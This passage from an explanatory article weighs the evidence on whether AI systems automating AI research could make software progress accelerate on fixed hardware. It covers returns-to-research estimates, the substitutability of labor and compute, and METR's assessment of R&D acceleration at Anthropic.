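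The intervals are this wide because there is little data. Companies rarely publish the compute behind their models, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so many of the trends are based on only a few models. The 2024 estimate also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the estimate in either direction, and that true progress could be as much as nine times slower.

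Some errors clearly exaggerate progress. Developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, and the usual accounting then leaves out the compute that went into the large model.

Since r counts doublings, it depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Epoch AI writes that a yearly gain of 10 times instead of 3 should raise the estimates of r several-fold, but in the laboratory calculation r rises by a factor of 2.1. The table shows the results of that calculation for different rates of software progress, with Ho and Whitfill's figures for staff and compute unchanged.

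| Software efficiency gain per year | r, staff as the only input | r, staff and compute both growing | r, hardware fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6 times | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50 times | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

With hardware fixed, software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for r to reach 1. But that figure depends heavily on the weight given to compute. If labor and compute each had a weight of one half, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, 10-fold progress a year would put r at about 1.07, while 3-fold progress would put it at about 0.5. The 10-fold rate may also be recent, since Epoch AI is unsure whether software improved this quickly before post-training became so important. It would be a mistake to compare a recent rate of progress with the growth of effort in earlier years.

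Measured progress can speed up without researchers finding more ideas, because some software improvements are worth more at larger scales. The post describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. The total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer is more than 20,000-fold when extrapolated to the scale of recent frontier models. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

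If this is right, developers made much of the measured progress by building larger models with ideas they already had. Effort and compute rose together, so attributing all the progress to effort overestimates r for a world with fixed hardware. The evidence is limited, since the experiments used at most a hundred-thousandth of the compute they were extrapolated to. Epoch AI also notes that models kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which scale cannot easily explain. Better training data is a more likely cause, and AI systems might be able to keep improving data without more hardware.

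## Does the comparison hold when AI systems do the research?

Every estimate of r for AI comes from years in which research labor and computing power grew together. If AI systems take over the research while hardware stays fixed, cognitive labor could grow a thousandfold without any increase in experimental compute. Historical values of r are a poor guide to that case unless additional cognitive labor can make up for the missing experiments.

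### How far labor can replace compute

Ho and Whitfill's baseline assumed that 1% more labor always raises research effort by the same percentage, however scarce compute becomes. A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function drops that assumption. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

S = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labor, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At σ = 1, the function takes the form that Ho and Whitfill used.

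Suppose ρ is −0.4, which is close to estimates for labor and capital in manufacturing. As L grows, L^(−0.4) shrinks toward zero, the sum in the brackets approaches ½, and S approaches (½)^(−2.5), or about 5.7. If λ = 1, research could never go faster than about six times today's pace, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers. The table shows research effort for other values of ρ, with compute fixed.

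| σ | ρ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 270 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows are fairly close together at 10 times the labor and very far apart at 1,000 times. Evidence from ordinary changes in a laboratory's budget therefore has to be precise to help much in forecasting full automation.

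Whitfill and Wu derive how the threshold for accelerating progress depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the fixed stock of compute eventually stops mattering, and progress accelerates whenever λ/β is above 1. If σ equals 1, λ/β multiplied by labor's weight has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, progress could accelerate only if β were negative, because research effort approaches a ceiling and, with any positive β, ideas keep getting harder to find. If β were negative, human researchers alone would have been enough to set off an explosion.

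### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A laboratory that can easily replace people with compute should respond by spending a larger share of its budget on compute, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should spend a larger share on people, because the compute each researcher needs now costs less. The laboratories moved their budgets toward compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

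This version treats all computation as equally useful for research. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the newest models, each test becomes more expensive as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran another version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, so they probably can't do without them. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Since σ can't be negative in theory, Whitfill and Wu treat this as zero, which would mean that extra labor without extra experiments adds nothing.

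The same shift in spending supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need computation in general or experiments near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were right, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate. The change is evidence against the 2.58 estimate, but only weak evidence for the −0.10 estimate.

They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. This assumption makes the number of experiments constant in the version with near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. An error in the ratio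 would be harmless if it stayed the same every year, but no one knows whether it did.

The higher estimate is also unstable. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different method of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Crossing that threshold matters less in practice than in theory. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's effort, and a thousandfold increase in labor would still raise effort about 16-fold, so progress could speed up enormously before reaching the limit.

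### Davidson's replies

Davidson argues that the number of experiments can grow even if hardware is fixed. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model, it also halves the compute needed for an experiment that trains one. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. When both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that λ/β is above 1. The efficiency of running AI researchers and the efficiency of running experiments may improve at different rates. If labor and compute are complements, the slower improvement limits the rate of progress, but progress still accelerates if returns are high enough in both.

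This answers the objection only if the experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow with the frontier models, an efficiency gain makes those models more powerful by the same factor, and the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run does not change. Davidson responds that a laboratory could stop advancing the frontier for a while. It would train models of a fixed capability with less and less compute, build up a huge AI workforce, and then use that workforce to develop more capable models. Until then it would gain more researchers but not smarter ones, so the plan depends on extra researchers of the same ability adding a lot to progress.

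He also points out that research compute per employee has not risen much since 2018 in Whitfill and Wu's data, which weakens the evidence that laboratories need near-frontier experiments. Both of their estimates also treat all labor as equally skilled, so they leave out how much more a better researcher could learn from each experiment.

In Whitfill and Wu's equations, that skill would affect the factor by which researchers can shrink an experiment and still predict the full-scale result. If they can extrapolate from a thousandth of the compute, they can run a thousand times as many tests. A constant factor doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, but one that kept rising as AI improved would remove the bottleneck, at least for a time. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs but may learn little from small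 tests about what works at ever larger scales.

Some delays would remain even with plenty of compute. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it. Improving a model after its main training run avoids part of this delay, but no one knows how much improvement this can produce.

### Gains that depend on scale or on data

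Small experiments are hardest to extrapolate from when a method's advantage appears mainly in large ones, as the transformer's does. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. With other studies' estimates for the improvements they did not test, the total was still below 100 times, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023.

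Extrapolating to the scale of 2023's large models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Measured in doublings, 88% of it came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which become more valuable with scale. The extrapolation is long and sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTM. If it is roughly right, a laboratory with fixed hardware can't expect software to keep improving at the historical rate. Cunningham and colleagues put Gundlach's rates of progress at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research effort triples each year, 1.5-fold progress would make the ratio of software's growth rate to research effort's only about 0.37.

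Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. Developers may have found methods suited to large scales because they expected to have ever more compute. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount, as a laboratory whose hardware had stopped growing would. Gundlach's experiments can't rule this out, because they tested improvements that the field had adopted while compute was growing rapidly. But nobody has measured how productive this alternative kind of research would be, so an explosion on fixed hardware remains possible, with no value of r established for it.

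A related objection, made by Beren Millidge in 2025, is that most of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, AI systems doing research would speed up progress only to the extent that they could also produce better data. For the text used in a model's main training run, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though the creators of one newer dataset claimed a factor of ten. That gain is substantial but small next to the total up to 2023.

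The objection is stronger for recent progress, which relies more on expert demonstrations and practice environments. Cunningham and colleagues reply that AI systems could help build those environments, whereas filtering web text seems to give a one-time boost. Whether this works depends on the subject. In mathematics, coding and much of AI research, a computer can check an answer quickly, so models can generate their own training data. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect progress to depend more on slow, expensive feedback from the real world. Software research could therefore accelerate well before AI improves as quickly at other work.

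### How much must each new model help?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research, instead of choosing a value of σ. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They put the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Judging from how scores rise with training compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the index. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or add about 15% per point.

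They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of what has happened. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas reaching 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

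The true figure is probably below 9%, because the engineers' estimate covers only labor and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If labor has a weight of one half in research effort, making labor four times as productive only doubles research effort, which works out to about 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast software has been improving. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which is below the 9%. With the 1.5-fold progress measured at small scale, the threshold would be about 42%. The calculation therefore can't show that AI research is safely below the threshold. It is mainly useful for identifying what laboratories would have to measure.

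Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

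METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, also found evidence of limits when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. If agents quickly exhaust the easy ideas, running many more agents adds less than the CES function implies, even when compute is plentiful.

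### The observed speedup at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the pace was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

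A doubled pace is evidence of a one-off speedup, since more research effort raises the growth rate whatever the value of r. Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. r is meant to measure whether it compounds on fixed hardware, but Anthropic's hardware was not fixed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weak evidence against a very low r, because AI was also taking over more of the work during those months, which could have hidden diminishing returns.

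METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by only 46%. By this model, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration, and the rest would not have happened with fixed hardware.
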